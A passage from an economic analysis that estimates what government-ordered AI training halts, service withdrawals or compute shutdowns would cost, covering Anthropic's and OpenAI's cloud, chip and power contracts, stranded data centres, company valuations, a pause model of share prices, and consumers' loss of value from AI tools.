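Of the $900.9 billion total, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The remaining payments run to 2045. At a discount rate of 8 percent a year, the total is worth about $570 billion to $640 billion today, depending on how early the payments after 2030 fall due.

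After a service withdrawal, Anthropic could pay only a fraction of that. It had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Excluding money from its share sale, that would cover 20 to 23 cents of each dollar owed, and less after staff and other creditors were paid. Google has also agreed to provide up to $20 billion of further financing, but part of it depends on revenue targets. Zinner notes that Google can defer that part, and Anthropic would lose it if its revenue stopped.

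A training halt could also break the contracts, but more slowly. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion in payments due in the first twelve months. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, but even that scenario assumes some growth. If a halt froze sales at today's level, Anthropic would run short of money within a few years, even with its models still in service.

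### Which promises Anthropic could cancel

| Agreement | Amount promised | Way out | Who loses if Anthropic cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google cloud | At least $121.3bn, to July 2033 | Serious breach by Google | Google |
| Amazon cloud | At least $110.0bn, to April 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon | Amazon |
| Microsoft cloud | At least $44.9bn, to mid-2033 | Serious breach by Microsoft, or capacity it has not delivered | Microsoft |
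| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn, into 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side, from early 2027 | SpaceX |
| Chip leases | $125.2bn of rent over five years | None reported | Chip owners, their lenders and guarantors |
| Power and sites | Terms of up to 20 years | None reported | Developers, lenders and perhaps electricity customers |

The SpaceXAI deal shows that leaving a contract early can cost far less than its full value. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculated that Anthropic could leave one of the two agreements by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. If an order came at the start of December and Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would owe four to six months of payments, or $12 billion to $19 billion out of a possible $120.5 billion.

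SpaceX would then have to find other customers. In June it told the US securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because computing was in short supply. That was reasonable then, but an emergency withdrawal would turn the shortage into a surplus. Anthropic already supplies about a third of SpaceX's revenue, if Bloomberg has correctly identified the unnamed customer in SpaceX's accounts.

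Some other agreements would lapse quickly. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, about half of its computing bill. Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is subject to termination rights or unmet conditions, such as a supplier obtaining financing. That sum can't include the whole SpaceXAI deal, because only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due in the first year, and SpaceXAI will charge that much in six weeks.

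The agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much harder to escape, because a ban on Claude would not be a breach by the supplier. Anthropic might invoke a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its control stop it from performing, or a clause on changes in the law. But force majeure clauses often exclude the duty to pay money. American courts can also excuse a party when a government order makes it impracticable to perform, or when an unexpected event destroys the whole purpose of the contract. They rarely accept the second excuse, and a company that promised to pay regardless of usage has arguably accepted the risk of having no use for the computers.

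The scope of the order would therefore affect who owes what. In a service withdrawal, Google could still deliver computing and Anthropic could still lawfully pay for it, so Anthropic would probably still have to pay until it ran out of money. In a compute shutdown, Google could not lawfully deliver the computing, so it would have little claim to payment. A legislature could cancel the contracts in the withdrawal law itself, but the suppliers would then bring their claims to the government.

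Bankruptcy would shrink some claims further. American law limits a landlord's claim for the unexpired part of a building lease to between one and three years' rent, which would exclude much of the rent due under a 20-year lease.

### One contract seen from both sides

Anthropic's $110 billion minimum is a cost to Anthropic and revenue to Amazon. Sean calculates that it equals about 19 percent of the $578 billion of signed future business that Amazon's cloud division reported at the end of September. Investors already count on that business when they price Amazon's shares.

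Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon come to $11 billion a year, with a present value of about $70 billion at a discount rate of 8 percent. If a service withdrawal halved the price of computing and Amazon rented the same capacity to other customers, Amazon would lose about $35 billion. The government should pay for that loss at most once. If it gave Anthropic the money to honour the contract, Amazon would have no loss to claim. Adding together Anthropic's broken promise ($70 billion), Amazon's lost revenue ($70 billion) and the fall in the value of Amazon's data centres ($35 billion) would overstate the loss as $175 billion.

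### OpenAI and Oracle

OpenAI has published no prospectus, so its commitments are less certain. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) put them at $730.4 billion in mid-November, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Its figures for Amazon imply roughly another $138 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave a similar total of $750 billion in September. Both totals may be low, because AIStockWire counts $671.5 billion for Anthropic, a quarter less than the company reports, and OpenAI may also have leases that outsiders have missed.

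OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $50 billion a year at the end of September, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The $730 billion OpenAI has promised is almost 15 years of revenue at that rate. Most of its contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much of that sum it would owe after a withdrawal. An estimator should try both extremes, with all the contracts fully binding and with all of them cancellable on short notice.

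Oracle looks like the most exposed of the large suppliers. It is relying on one customer, OpenAI, for a promised $300 billion. To fulfill that contract, it had agreed to $260 billion of leases that had not yet started, with terms of 15 to 19 years (digest by the Chinese financial site 中财网, *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压*, 2026). Oracle has warned that the leases may not match its customers' contracts. On November 20 it announced that it had fully funded the OpenAI work through share sales, bond sales and supplier credit (EconoTimes, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*, 2026). If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would have to keep paying landlords and bondholders out of its software business, and they would bear the loss if it couldn't.

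### The industry totals

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the Financial Times found nearly $1.5 trillion of purchase commitments at six hyperscalers, much of it for AI, plus roughly $1.5 trillion of lease obligations. The purchase figure is probably already out of date, because Google's $924 billion at the end of September would leave less than $600 billion for the other five.

A purchase commitment stays off the buyer's balance sheet until the seller delivers, and the big buyers do not all count these commitments the same way (Sean, 2026, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*). That helps explain why totals vary so much. In July, the newspaper Nikkei counted $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet liabilities at five American technology companies, eight times the level about four years earlier, according to Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants*.

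The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, gives a larger figure of slightly more than $4 trillion in potential exposure. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) says this covers debt already issued as well as leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. The figure includes SpaceX alongside Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. It is not an estimate of losses, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. Most of the Financial Times' $3 trillion is presumably inside the $4 trillion, so adding the two would count the same leases and orders twice. Adding the $1.6 trillion that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised would also double-count much of it, because hyperscalers lease buildings and order chips partly to serve those two customers.

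Face value especially overstates the waste from cancelling orders for chips that nobody has made yet. At Nvidia's margin, cancelling a $100 billion order would waste at most $25 billion of parts and work, and less if the makers had barely started. The other $75 billion is profit Nvidia hoped to earn, which belongs in a valuation of the company.

### Bonds and private loans

The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Debt does not add to the stranded value, because a lender has a claim on the same chips and buildings as the owner and loses money only after the owner's share is gone. Most of these bonds are also claims on whole companies,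 so Microsoft, for example, could repay its bondholders with revenue from office software.

Private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks or public markets) can depend on a single customer. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were selling to lenders. A company set up for the purpose would buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic. The reported debt consisted of $31 billion of senior notes and $4.5 billion of junior notes, whose holders lose money first. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, would support the senior notes if the chips were worth too little.

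Suppose the chips were worth as much as the debt before a service withdrawal and kept 25 to 50 percent of their value afterwards, the range estimated for hardware in general. If Anthropic also stopped paying rent, the lenders would be short by $18 billion to $27 billion. The junior notes would absorb $4.5 billion of that loss, and the wording of the guarantee would determine how Broadcom and the senior lenders split the remaining $13 billion to $22 billion. Broadcom's shareholders could therefore have one of the larger claims in a buyout, although the company runs no frontier model.

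### Power plants and utilities

Power contracts last longest. According to Global Data Center Hub, some of Anthropic's power and data-centre agreements run for 20 years, with payments that rise every year. Under take-or-pay terms, Anthropic must pay for computing even if it uses none, and it must also cover uncapped fuel costs. Its chip leases with Broadcom last only five years. Global Data Center Hub concludes that a gas plant built for these sites would have no other source of income if the tenant stopped paying. That seems a little too pessimistic, since other buyers want turbines and a plant with a grid connection can sell its power elsewhere. The risk is serious for a plant that serves one remote site and has no grid connection.

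A regulated utility can pass on some of its loss when a data centre closes. It may have built lines and substations expecting decades of sales to the site. It can first collect any minimum charges, exit fees or deposits its contract provides, then ask the regulator to let it charge other customers for the rest. Its shareholders lose only if the regulator refuses.

Anthropic has publicly promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause, including the cost of grid equipment. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data-centre provider's power contract. Both promises would be worth little if a service withdrawal ended its revenue. Households near an Amazon or Google site are safer, because those companies would still have other income. For each utility, an estimator should treat any costs not covered by deposits or by guarantees from solvent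 companies as a possible claim by electricity customers.

### What the contracts add to the stranded value

The main addition is unfinished data centres that landlords are building for tenants such as Oracle and Microsoft. Their cost does not appear in the tenants' capital expenditure, so the earlier count largely missed it. Five hyperscalers had about $1.16 trillion of future lease payments by the summer of 2026, most of them on leases that had not started. If the typical lease lasts 17 years and starts in a year and a half, the payments are worth about $580 billion today, half their face value. Landlords would not plan to spend more than that on the sites. If they have spent a quarter of it so far, which is a guess, about $145 billion is at risk.

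The salvage rates for buildings and power equipment then give a stranded value of up to $15 billion in a training halt, $35 billion to $75 billion in a service withdrawal and $95 billion to $125 billion in a compute shutdown. The upper ends of these ranges are safer estimates, because a half-built data centre is harder to sell than a finished one. Chip makers' unsold stocks, perhaps $30 billion at cost, would add a little more. Using satellite images and building permits to replace the guess at landlords' spending would improve the estimate more than another search for the true total of signed contracts.

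## Valuing the companies

The world's AI data centres and chips are worth about $1.1 trillion, and by the end of November 2026 investors valued Anthropic alone at more than that. A share price includes profits that owners expect over decades, many of them from models nobody has built yet. Owners would lose those expected profits if the government repaid only what they had spent, and taxpayers would pay for those profits if it covered the whole fall in share prices.

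How much of a company's value is exposed depends on what it does besides frontier AI. Frontier AI is almost the entire business of Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceX (which owns xAI), Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also have large businesses that would survive a withdrawal, so an estimator has to separate the value of their AI business from the rest. Nvidia, Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers sell to AI companies, so their loss depends on how much demand disappears.

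The simplest measure of a company's value is its market value, the share price times the number of shares. A sum-of-the-parts valuation prices each business inside a company separately. A discounted-profit valuation adds up expected future profits, giving less weight to later ones. An event study estimates a loss from how share prices move on the day news breaks.

### Anthropic's two market values

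Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. Anthropic (2026) reports that investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, and that seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion worth at the same price. The shares closed at $97.17 that day. At that closing price, Bhuiyan (2026) valued the company at $1.3 trillion, while ABC News (2026) put it at roughly $1.75 trillion, about $450 billion more.

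The difference comes from the share count. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Anthropic has about 7.73 billion Class A shares and 5.64 billion Class N shares. At $97.17 each, these 13.37 billion shares are worth $1.30 trillion. Dividing $1.75 trillion by $97.17 gives 18.0 billion shares, which is the fully diluted count. It includes shares Anthropic may have to issue to employees with stock options or awards and to holders of convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares).

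Both counts remain in use, which can mislead anyone comparing news reports. On November 30, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.85% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) valued the company at $1.32 trillion, at about $100 a share. Three days later, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) valued it at nearly $2.2 trillion, at $122.14 a share. The reported value rose by two-thirds on a 22 percent rise in the share price.

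The issued count is too low for a buyout because it leaves out the claims of employees and noteholders, who would also lose money. The fully diluted count is somewhat too high because employees must pay a fixed price to turn options into shares. If the share price is $100 and the fixed price is $20, a billion options are worth about $80 billion, not $100 billion. Anthropic's three special classes of shares add nothing to the total because they have no economic rights, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

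Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on November 30, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). At that price, the company is worth $1.42 trillion on issued shares and $1.92 trillion fully diluted.

Some of that value is cash, which a withdrawal would not destroy. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash at the end of September and raised about $118 billion in November, so it held roughly $250 billion before fees and the quarter's spending. Enterprise value, the market value of a company's shares plus its debt minus its cash, leaves this money out. In a service withdrawal, Anthropic's suppliers would probably collect most of the cash under their contracts, which would reduce their claims on the government. Subtracting the cash leaves $1.2 to $1.7 trillion. The lower figure ignores the convertible notes, so the true value is probably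 closer to the higher one.

A government lawyer might argue that Anthropic is worth far less because it loses money. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개* (Lee, 2026) explains that most of the first half's loss of about $80 billion was an accounting loss on the convertible notes. In the same six months, Anthropic's operations generated about $3.45 billion in cash after spending on long-lived assets.

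### OpenAI's funding round

OpenAI has no public share price. In early November it raised $11 billion in a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. The round could bring in up to $9 billion more (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

So investors who bought less than 1 percent of the company set the price for all of it. Investors in private rounds also usually receive preferred shares, whose holders get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company fails. Multiplying the price of a preferred share by the total number of shares therefore overstates the value of the ordinary ones.

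Even so, $1.25 trillion is in line with Anthropic's price relative to revenue. It is about 25 times OpenAI's yearly revenue at the end of September, while Anthropic's market value is 21 to 28 times its own, depending on the share count. This is only weak confirmation, since the same optimism about AI affects both prices. With OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, the two developers are together worth $2.4 trillion to $2.9 trillion.

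### How much of the price is expected growth

To discount future profits, an analyst divides each year's profit by one plus the discount rate, once for every year of waiting:

**value = profit in year 1 ÷ (1 + r) + profit in year 2 ÷ (1 + r)² + …**

If the profit stays the same forever, the sum equals the yearly profit divided by the discount rate, r. At a rate of 10 percent, $1 billion a year forever is worth $10 billion today.

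Anthropic's sales are running at $68 billion a year. If they never grew and the company kept a quarter of them as profit, it would be worth $170 billion. That is about 12 percent of $1.4 trillion, the middle of the range for its enterprise value, so expected growth accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that value.

A training halt would end the growth that comes from better models. Sales could still rise as more businesses adopted existing models. Profit margins could rise too, because Anthropic would no longer be spending money on developing new models, although its computing contracts would limit the saving. But if developers had similar models and none could improve theirs, they might compete by cutting prices. The table shows the share of a $1.4 trillion value that would disappear, assuming that sales reach their new level immediately and then stay there.

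| Yearly sales after a training halt | Loss if a quarter of sales is profit | Loss if half of sales is profit |
|---|---|---|
| $68bn (no growth) | 88% | 76% |
| $136bn | 76% | 51% |
| $204bn | 64% | 27% |

A loss of half to three-quarters of a company's value seems reasonable. In a service withdrawal, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose 90 to 100 percent, since they would have little left besides staff, brands and perhaps some weaker models that stayed legal.

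### Separating the AI business from the rest

SpaceX was worth about $1.95 trillion on November 19, according to ABC News, but that includes its rocket launch and satellite internet businesses. Revenue is clearly a poor way to estimate how much of that value comes from AI. Anthropic's contract probably supplies about a third of SpaceX's revenue, so dividing the company by revenue would value the contract at $650 billion. But either side can soon cancel the contract, and it is worth no more than about $100 billion after discounting and running costs. SpaceX's own AI models would add something to that.

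The data centres of the five American hyperscalers are a better starting point. They account for roughly $780 billion of the $1.1 trillion. In the Carnegie model, a data centre is worth about 2.6 times what it cost to build. At that ratio, investors would value the five companies' AI computing at about $2.05 trillion. The extra $1.27 trillion is profit the investors expect. Google's Gemini models run in these data centres, so the $2.05 trillion already includes part of what Gemini earns.

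This method leaves out the companies' shares in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's amended prospectus, the holders of Class N shares are mainly strategic business partners. At the end of November those shares were worth $600 billion, and most of that was also included in the market values of companies such as Amazon and Google. A government that paid for the full fall in every company's share price would pay for the same Anthropic shares twice.

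### How much demand would disappear for suppliers

Nvidia was worth $4.93 trillion on October 30, according to The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world's most valuable company* (2026). By November 19 it was worth $3.6 trillion, and the next day Alphabet overtook it, as البيان's *«إنفيديا» تتراجع إلى رابع أكبر شركة في العالم في القيمة السوقية* (2026) reported. Without any government order, Nvidia had lost $1.3 trillion in under three weeks, more than the value of all the world's AI data centres and chips.

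Nvidia's sales depend on customers adding chips, so they would fall much further than chip use. The world had about 48 million H100 equivalents at the end of November, including those not yet installed. After a service withdrawal, the remaining uses would need only about 19 million. Demand from those uses would take 16 months to fill the existing chips if it doubled every year, or 27 months if it grew by half each year. Until then, customers would have little reason to buy new chips at full price.

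Suppose a company's shares cost 20 times its yearly profit. Each year without profit then removes about 5 percent of its value. If Nvidia lost two years of profit and then sold to a market half the size, it would keep about 45 percent of its value and lose $2.0 trillion. A training halt would cost it about one year of profit and leave about three-quarters of its market, reducing its value by roughly 29 percent, or $1.0 trillion. Both estimates of the loss are probably low. Frontier developers' use of computing has been growing faster than other customers', and Nvidia could hardly keep its present margins while its customers were selling used chips.

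Other suppliers have more alternatives. TSMC also makes chips for phones and computers. Memory makers could sell much of the memory that data centres no longer needed to phone and computer makers, but at far lower prices, which would hurt them badly after the price rises of 2026. Broadcom could lose future sales and the money it has put at risk by guaranteeing debt on Anthropic's leased chips.

### Reading a loss from one day's share prices

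An event study compares the percentage change in a company's share price on the day of some news with the change an investor would have expected without the news. The difference is the abnormal return, and multiplying it by the company's market value the day before gives an estimate of the news's effect in dollars.

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17.0 percent, their largest one-day drop of the year. The company had been worth about $3.5 trillion and lost roughly $590 billion of that. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released a model called R1 that performed nearly as well as the best American models and seemed to have cost much less to train, so investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips.

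The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5 percent that day. Nvidia's shares typically moved about twice as much as the index, so an investor would have expected them to fall 3 percent. That leaves an abnormal return of −14 percent, or a loss of about $490 billion. But Nvidia made up nearly 7 percent of the index and caused most of its fall. Without Nvidia, the index would have fallen only about 0.4 percent, which raises the estimated abnormal loss to about $570 billion.

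Nvidia's shares rose 8.9 percent the next day, reducing the loss to about $335 billion. Over the two days they fell 9.6 percent, while the rest of the market hardly moved. The starting date is also debatable, since DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier.

Shares would move in the same way on news that made a withdrawal more likely, but the price would reflect only part of the loss. To estimate the full loss, an analyst divides the abnormal fall by the increase in the probability of a withdrawal. If a draft law raised that probability from 5 to 15 percent and Anthropic's shares fell 8 percent more than expected, the implied loss from an actual withdrawal would be 80 percent. If the probability had really risen by 16 points, the implied loss would be only 50 percent. Forecasting websites such as Manifold could supply the probabilities. Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian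 Investor, lists several Manifold questions about an AI pause.

Anthropic's shares are still too erratic for an event study. On November 30 they rose 15.86 percent while the Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). AiSeek notes that the rebound coincided with debate about proposals to slow some AI development. A careless analyst would conclude that those proposals made Anthropic about $175 billion more valuable. That is possible if investors thought limits would protect Anthropic from competitors. But the shares had also fallen 13 percent at one point on November 24 for no immediately clear reason, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026).

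### McCluskey's model of a pause

In May 2026 McCluskey published a model of how an AI pause would affect American share prices, partly because he was worried about his investments. In his scenario, governments decide in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. An international agency then restricts data centres above a certain power for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, though cheaper computing encourages more use of existing models. AI progress slows to a fifth of its former speed, and other high-performance computing slows by 15 percent.

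McCluskey expects AI to improve after the pause at half the speed it would have reached without regulation. Without a pause, he expects investors in 2028 to predict that economic growth will rise gradually to 30 percent a year by 2040. He expects a pause to hold interest rates in 2029 to about 7 percent instead of 11 percent, and the lower rates would help companies outside AI. He assumes that share prices before the pause are not a bubble, and that investors briefly overreact when it begins.

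The S&P 500 immediately falls by 27.8 percent, or $20.0 trillion. A year later it is still down 17.6 percent, or $12.7 trillion.

| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | $8.0tn | $4.50tn (56.2%) | $3.96tn (49.5%) |
| Hyperscalers | $22.0tn | $7.51tn (34.1%) | $5.23tn (23.8%) |
| Frontier developers | $3.0tn | $2.07tn (68.9%) | $1.92tn (63.9%) |
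| AI applications | $4.0tn | $1.74tn (43.6%) | $1.36tn (34.1%) |
| Companies outside AI | $35.0tn | $4.20tn (12.0%) | $0.22tn (0.6%) |

The $20 trillion is far too high as a buyout price. It includes $4.2 trillion in losses at companies outside AI, which recover nearly all of that within a year. Those losses come mostly from panic, and a government that covered them would be compensating owners for a fall that was about to reverse.

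McCluskey tested how the result changes with his assumptions:

| Assumption | Range tested | Fall in S&P 500 | Fall in hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | Low to high | 22.5–31.8% | 26.8–40.4% |
| How much of AI's near-term value needs new training | Low to high | 22.2–31.2% | 26.3–38.9% |
| Speed of progress after the pause | 75% to 30% of unregulated speed | 24.5–30.3% | 29.5–37.7% |
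| Growth of available computing | 40% to 80% a year | 24.1–30.8% | 29.0–38.4% |
| Length of the pause | 1 to 4 years | 27.5–29.6% | 33.7–36.7% |
| Useful tasks left for AI to take on | Few to many | 27.1–28.4% | 33.2–34.9% |

When he varied the first two assumptions together, the fall in the S&P 500 ranged from 18.9 to 35.9 percent. Those ranges are fairly narrow for a forecast this speculative, but he assumed in every test that growth would reach 30 percent. An investor who expected ordinary growth would have paid much less for AI shares and so would have less to lose.

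The length of the pause hardly matters in the model, because most of the loss comes after the pause ends. Without a pause, AI revenue rises from $570 billion in 2026 to about $200 trillion in 2040, which is more than the world economy produces today. With a two-year pause, it reaches $26 trillion. The yearly differences add up to about $543 trillion of lost revenue. Only $1.8 trillion of that is lost during the pause, while 70 percent is lost from 2038 to 2040.

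McCluskey's summary also contains an "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.5 trillion. This can't be right because the model values all the AI sectors together at only $37 trillion before the pause. The figure is exactly 7.5 times the present value of the lost revenue, $111.9 trillion. He seems to have multiplied the total revenue lost over many years by a price-to-sales ratio, which should be applied to a single year's revenue. A company can't be worth more than all the revenue it will ever collect. If a quarter of the lost revenue would have been profit, the loss would be $28 trillion, which is still enormous because of the growth expected in the late 2030s.

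The percentages for individual sectors are more useful. His 69 percent loss for frontier developers is within the range of half to three-quarters from Anthropic's own figures. His 56 percent for semiconductors is much higher than the 29 percent estimated for Nvidia in a training halt, partly because his scenario keeps AI development slow after the pause ends. Even his figures may be too low for a permanent service withdrawal, because existing models keep earning money throughout his pause.

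### The price of one share and the price of a company

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its total number of shares, but the price comes from trades among a few buyers and sellers. Investors bought only about 8.4 percent of Anthropic in its public offering, and most other holders cannot sell yet. MarketWatch calculates that about 1.6 billion more shares will become available by early February, which would more than double the number on the market. If many holders sell, the price will probably fall.

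For now, buyers are competing for a small supply of AI shares. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Semafor that demand far outstrips supply. Anthropic is about to join the Nasdaq 100 index, and *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) says this could push its share price higher. Funds that track the index have to buy the shares whatever they cost.

Prices can fall just as abruptly. *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (Duprey, 2026) described the first four days of trading, and an analyst quoted in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) called the fall "the real price discovery". Yet the shares rose from a low of $73.85 on November 25 to $122.14 on December 3. The valuation date set by law could therefore change the cost of a buyout by hundreds of billions of dollars.

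A market price might also be too low. An owner who could sell at $106 and doesn't presumably wants more, so a buyer who needed every share would have to keep raising the offer. Buyers of whole companies often pay 20 to 40 percent above the market price, partly because they gain control. That premium makes less sense for Anthropic, because someone who bought every ordinary share still wouldn't control it. Its founders' company holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board.

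The late-November prices probably overstate what a buyer would pay for the whole of Anthropic. The $83 offering price is better evidence, because investors bought 1.44 billion shares at that price, including those in the private sale. It is 22 percent below the price at the end of November and values the company at about $1.1 trillion on issued shares, or $1.5 trillion fully diluted.

### The fall in company values

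The table below uses market prices from November 2026. For Anthropic and OpenAI, it applies the losses estimated above to their combined value of $2.4 trillion to $2.9 trillion. For the five American hyperscalers, the lower figures include only their share of stranded data centres and chips. The higher figures add expected profits from AI computing, half of them in a training halt and all of them in the other two cases. Nvidia's loss in a training halt ranges from 29 percent to McCluskey's 56 percent. The table assumes Nvidia would lose 55 to 75 percent in a service withdrawal and 85 to 95 percent in a compute shutdown. The shutdown would leave it little besides graphics cards and chips for small sites.

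| | Training halt | Service withdrawal | Compute shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $1.2–2.2tn | $2.2–2.9tn | $2.2–2.9tn |
| AI business of five hyperscalers | $0.1–0.8tn | $0.3–1.8tn | $0.6–2.0tn |
| Nvidia | $1.0–2.0tn | $2.0–2.7tn | $3.1–3.4tn |
| Total | $2.3–5.0tn | $4.5–7.4tn | $5.9–8.3tn |

These totals leave out SpaceX, Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers, which would raise them. The table already includes the hyperscalers' stranded data centres and chips, so adding the earlier figures for stranded hardware would count most of that loss twice. Nvidia's row is the easiest to dispute, because almost all of it is profit on chips that nobody has ordered yet, and a government could decide not to compensate Nvidia for that profit.

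## Estimating lost revenue and the losses of customers and the wider economy

A fall in share prices measures what owners would lose. People who use Claude or ChatGPT every day would also be worse off, businesses would have to rebuild software, and builders would lose work. Governments usually don't compensate people for these losses, but a total of all losses has to include them.

### What the industry sells

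Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, up 45 percent from the second quarter and equivalent to just under $70 billion a year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue hadn't changed in two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections. Epoch AI estimates that the revenue of China's six leading AI companies is about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, or roughly $12 billion a year. The total for all these companies is about $130 billion a year, excluding what Google, Meta and SpaceX earn from their own models.

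Reliable revenue totals don't seem to exist for cloud AI services or for applications that other companies build on these models, so any estimate is rough. Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing. OpenAI used almost 50% more chips than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but its spending has grown more slowly since, so it probably spends $45 billion to $60 billion a year. Cloud companies may therefore sell the two companies $85 billion to $100 billion of computing a year, not counting the AI services they sell to other customers.

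The estimate for applications starts from what businesses pay the developers. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that consumers provide about 20 percent of Anthropic's revenue and 60 percent of OpenAI's, which leaves about $75 billion a year from businesses. Suppose half of that pays for models inside products that the businesses resell, and that they charge twice what the models cost them. Application sales would then be about $75 billion a year, though the true figure could easily be half or double that.

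Adding up revenue across these layers would count the same money several times. If a customer pays $20 for a coding tool, the tool's maker might pay Anthropic $10, and Anthropic might pay a cloud company $6. The three companies would report $36 of revenue between them, although the customer spent only $20.

### Why lost revenue overstates the loss

When a company stops selling, it also stops paying many of its costs. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the third quarter at 11 percent of revenue, or about $7.5 billion a year at the current pace. The company's later accounts show an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, presumably because they include costs that the adjusted figure leaves out. A year of lost profit is therefore at most about a tenth of a year of lost revenue. If Anthropic still made minimum payments for computing, its suppliers would lose less.

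The fall in Anthropic's share price would already include its expected profits, so a government that paid for both would pay twice.

Lost profit is a better measure when a withdrawal is short and share prices recover afterwards. In one such case, on June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access on July 1. Anthropic's average revenue that quarter, across all its models, was about $2.4 billion per 19 days, the length of the suspension. It probably lost only a small part of that, because its other models stayed in service.

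### What consumers would lose

Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a $20 subscription gets $30 of value beyond the price, which economists call consumer surplus. It does not appear in revenue or share prices, and it can be large for AI because most users pay nothing.

In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a sum of money. The researchers offered each person a single sum, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. From the share who refused at each price, they calculated that the average user would want $124.50 a month. They then multiplied:

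**$124.50 × 115 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year**

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the total to $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users had grown, while the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

A minority of users account for most of this value. Half of all users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12 percent refused even $500, the most the calculation allows for any one person. If those people would also have refused $1,000, raising the cap to $1,000 would add $60 a month to the average and bring the March total to about $255 billion. People might also want more than twelve times as much to give up AI permanently as to give it up for one month.

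The total may also be too high. Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people who answer online surveys may use AI more than most. About a quarter of respondents had access to a paid subscription. If that held for the 56 percent of American adults who use generative AI, roughly 14 percent of adults would have paid access. But Egan and colleagues studied card payments by 174 million consumers and found that only 2.9 percent paid for a major AI service in April 2026. Employers pay for some subscriptions, which explains part of the gap, but the survey probably still has too many heavy users. Nearly half of respondents used AI for work, so some of the $183 billion may overlap with losses that businesses would report.

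### How far older and open models could stand in

The survey asked about losing every AI tool, but after a service withdrawal people could still use whatever weaker models the order allowed.

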